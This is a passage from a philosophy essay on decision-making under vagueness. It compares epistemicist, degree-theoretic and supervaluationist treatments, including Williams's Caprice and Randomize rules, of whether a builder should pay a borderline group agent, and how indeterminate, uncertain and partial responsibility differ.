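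Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, call this policy of rejecting whatever one knows to be indeterminate "rejectionism", and name Field as its leading defender. They also show that it follows from assumptions that look harmless. For the builder, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who is certain that the group is an agent should be certain that it is determinately an agent.
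2. So, on the supposition that the group is an agent, she should be certain that it is determinately one.
3. If one claim is certain on the supposition of another, she should be at least as confident of it as of the other.
4. So she should be at least as confident that the group is determinately an agent as that it is an agent.
5. She is certain that it is not determinately an agent, so she should have no confidence that it is one.

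The same argument works for "The group is not an agent". Santorio and Williams find the conclusion implausible as a general rule. Someone who thinks it is still indeterminate whether she will catch this afternoon's train should be unsure whether she will, rather than disbelieve it. They conclude that at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but don't settle which. Epistemicists can reject line 1, because supposing that the group is an agent doesn't involve supposing that anyone could know it. Rejecting line 1 is harder for supervaluationists who think that "determinately P" follows from "P".

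### The expected costs

The epistemicist's builder can now compare her options as she would compare any two bets.

| | If the group is an agent | If it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the group | 0 | 10 | 10 × 10/21 ≈ 4.8 |
| Don't pay | 30 | 0 | 30 × 11/21 ≈ 15.7 |

She should pay. Wrongly refusing is three times as bad as wrongly paying, so she should pay whenever she is more than 25% confident that the group is an agent. With her confidence spread evenly, that means paying when c is 48 or more. This threshold comes from how bad each mistake is and how confident she is, so it isn't evidence of where agency begins.

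Degree theorists can reach the same figures, since a builder who follows Smith multiplies the same costs by the same confidence. But degrees of truth can also affect the costs themselves. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird that values blue things. If the value of a scene is the sum of the degrees to which the things in it are blue, then two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 are together worth 1.2, more than one clearly blue object. By a similar rule, not paying the group breaks the builder's first promise to degree 11/21, which costs 15.7, and paying it breaks the second to degree 10/21, which costs 4.8.

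On this second reading, the builder takes no risk, because the cost itself depends on the degree of truth and refusing to pay costs her exactly 15.7. If epistemicism is right, refusing will cost her either 0 or 30, and 15.7 is only the average. A cautious person who would accept a higher average cost to avoid any chance of losing 30 therefore has a reason to do so only if epistemicism is right.

This method doesn't help the rejectionist's builder. She has zero confidence that the group is an agent and zero confidence that it isn't, so multiplying the losses by her confidence gives 0 for both options. Both would still be 0 if the loss from breaking the first promise were 3,000.

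### Choosing among precisifications

Supervaluationism alone doesn't tell the builder what to do, because paying is better on 11 of the 21 precisifications and worse on the other ten. She could give each precisification a 1/21 chance of being right, which would again give 4.8 and 15.7, but she would need a reason to assign those chances when she doesn't think any of the precisifications is the right one.

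Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, proposes two other rules, Caprice and Randomize. Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one precisification, so the builder may either pay or not pay. Under Randomize, she chooses at random, with the chance of each option equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. Her chance of paying should therefore be 11/21.

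Her later choices have to fit this one. Suppose she could reserve the money for the group for a small fee and cancel later. If she reserved it on one precisification and cancelled on another, she would lose the fee for nothing, whether or not the group is an agent. To prevent this, Williams has her drop the precisifications that conflict with her past choices. Once she pays the group at c = 53, only the thresholds from 43 to 53 remain. If she later faces the same choice about a similar group at c = 50, 8 of the remaining 11 favour paying, so her chance of paying is 8/11 instead of the original 8/21. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* opposes such rules, arguing that no norms of rationality essentially bind a person across time, and offers alternatives to Williams's theory.

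Both rules forbid the builder from letting a fair coin decide. Her expected cost would be 15 on the precisifications where the group is an agent and 5 on the others. Each precisification has an option that costs 0, so tossing the coin is not the best option on any of them. Choosing at random herself is different, because she then simply pays or doesn't pay. Williams calls this preference for making the choice oneself "both intriguing and puzzling".

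Compromises fail for the same reason. Suppose a token payment would cost 3 if the group is not an agent and 5 if it is. Its expected cost is about 4.0, so an epistemicist should prefer it to paying in full. But it is not the best option on any precisification, so Williams's rules exclude it. His example is a patient on the border between life and death. Excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A doctor who didn't know which was the case might sensibly hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment, but Williams's theory forbids this if there is no fact to know.

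The rules also don't depend on how much is at stake. Many people will find it hard to accept that the chance of paying would still be 11/21 if breaking the promise to the group cost 3,000 and breaking the promise to the investors still cost 10.

Williams's main defence is that nobody can criticise the builder's choice from a neutral position. Someone who blames her for not paying has to assume that the group is an agent, which is just as arbitrary as assuming that it isn't. On his preferred account, she makes up her mind about an unsettled question and acts on her answer. This account holds that one precisification is correct but that it is indeterminate which, rather than equating truth with supertruth.

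In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams adds that people should avoid such judgement calls when they can. Suppose someone has promised the bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The spoon is clearly the better choice, but a rule that permits any act that is not determinately wrong would allow both. Williams explains that the spoon is better because bringing the fork, though it may turn out to be right, is not a reliable way to keep the promise. Likewise, if the investors released the builder from her promise to them, she should pay the group, because paying would then break no promise on any precisification.

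### When the moral threshold is vague

One might avoid all this by treating the builder's problem as one about words. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, treats calling a fully visible apple "large" as proposing a plan for using the word, not reporting a further fact about the apple. On this view, someone who knows all about the hundred has no further fact to be confident or doubtful about, and only has to decide how to use "agent".

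Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives a reason to think that this won't always be enough. Someone who can't decide whether to call a reddish-orange patch red can stop worrying once she realises that the rules for the word leave the case open. But if she is wondering whether it is permissible to destroy a nineteen-week fetus, she still has to decide what to do, even if the rules for "permissible" also leave that case open.

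Dougherty also argues that moral terms can be vague in their own right. It seems permissible to save a friend instead of two or three strangers, but not instead of a whole crowd, and no exact number marks the limit. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, builds a sorites series from a duty to give £10 a month to charity. If one ought to give £10, one ought to give £10.01, and enough of these steps lead to the absurd conclusion that one ought to give away everything. Neither example depends on vagueness about who counts as a friend or what counts as a pound.

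Making "agent" exact might not settle what we owe to groups or what they owe us. Dougherty suggests that a morally responsible agent might be one that is rational, governs itself and can act for moral reasons. Something with only two of these features might then be a borderline case. A group could clearly meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency and still be a borderline case of a responsible agent. Even if "agent" and "responsible" are unclear in the same cases, vagueness in one need not explain vagueness in the other. Both may be unclear because a group resembles a person in some important ways and a crowd in others.

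Epistemicists can say that these moral thresholds are exact but hidden. Dougherty points out that some moral facts would then be unknowable, so nobody could act on them, although many philosophers think moral facts must be able to guide action. Dougherty adds that the line between right and wrong might matter less than we suppose. If a group has a claim at c = 53 but not at c = 52, one shared decision about cleaning days determines whether it has one, and it is hard to believe that anything of great moral importance depends on that.

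### Uncertain, indeterminate and partial responsibility

Suppose a shipment of glassware worth $21,000 travels on a bad road and arrives in pieces. Saying that the hundred are "sort of" responsible could mean any of three things.

If the logs are lost, an investigator may be unsure who is responsible. She might be 11/21 confident that a group that is clearly an agent chose the road, and 10/21 confident that a single warehouse agent did. Whoever chose the road owes the full $21,000, so the group owes either that or nothing, and charging it $11,000 is sure to be wrong. She might still accept $11,000 in a settlement to limit the risk of a worse mistake. But that sum reflects her doubt rather than the group's share of the blame, and she would have no reason to keep to it if the logs turned up.

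Their responsibility may instead be indeterminate. Suppose the logs show that the road was chosen through the shared procedure, but c is 53 and only a group agent could be responsible. More logs would not settle whether the group is responsible. It owes $21,000 on 11 precisifications and nothing on the other ten, and it does not owe $11,000 on any of them. On Williams's account, the investigator must make a judgement and then apply it to similar groups.

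Finally, their responsibility may be partial. Suppose the group is clearly an agent and chose the bad road, but an outside packer also used too little padding. If the group bears a third of the responsibility, it owes $7,000. A proportionate response is exactly right here, even if nothing is vague or unknown, because the group has a definite share of the responsibility.

A degree theorist might object that indeterminate responsibility is partial too, since "The group is responsible" is true to degree 11/21, but a sentence can be partly true without the responsibility it describes being partial. If it is half true that a teenager is an adult, it doesn't follow that he owes half the adult fare. To charge the group $11,000, a degree theorist would need a further moral rule, much like the one for the bower bird, that reduces a debt according to how true the sentence describing it is. Suppose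 a group at c = 53 shared the blame with a careless packer, so that it would owe $7,000 if it is an agent and nothing if it is not. Without the further rule, multiplying $7,000 by 11/21 would give a sum that the group owes in neither case.
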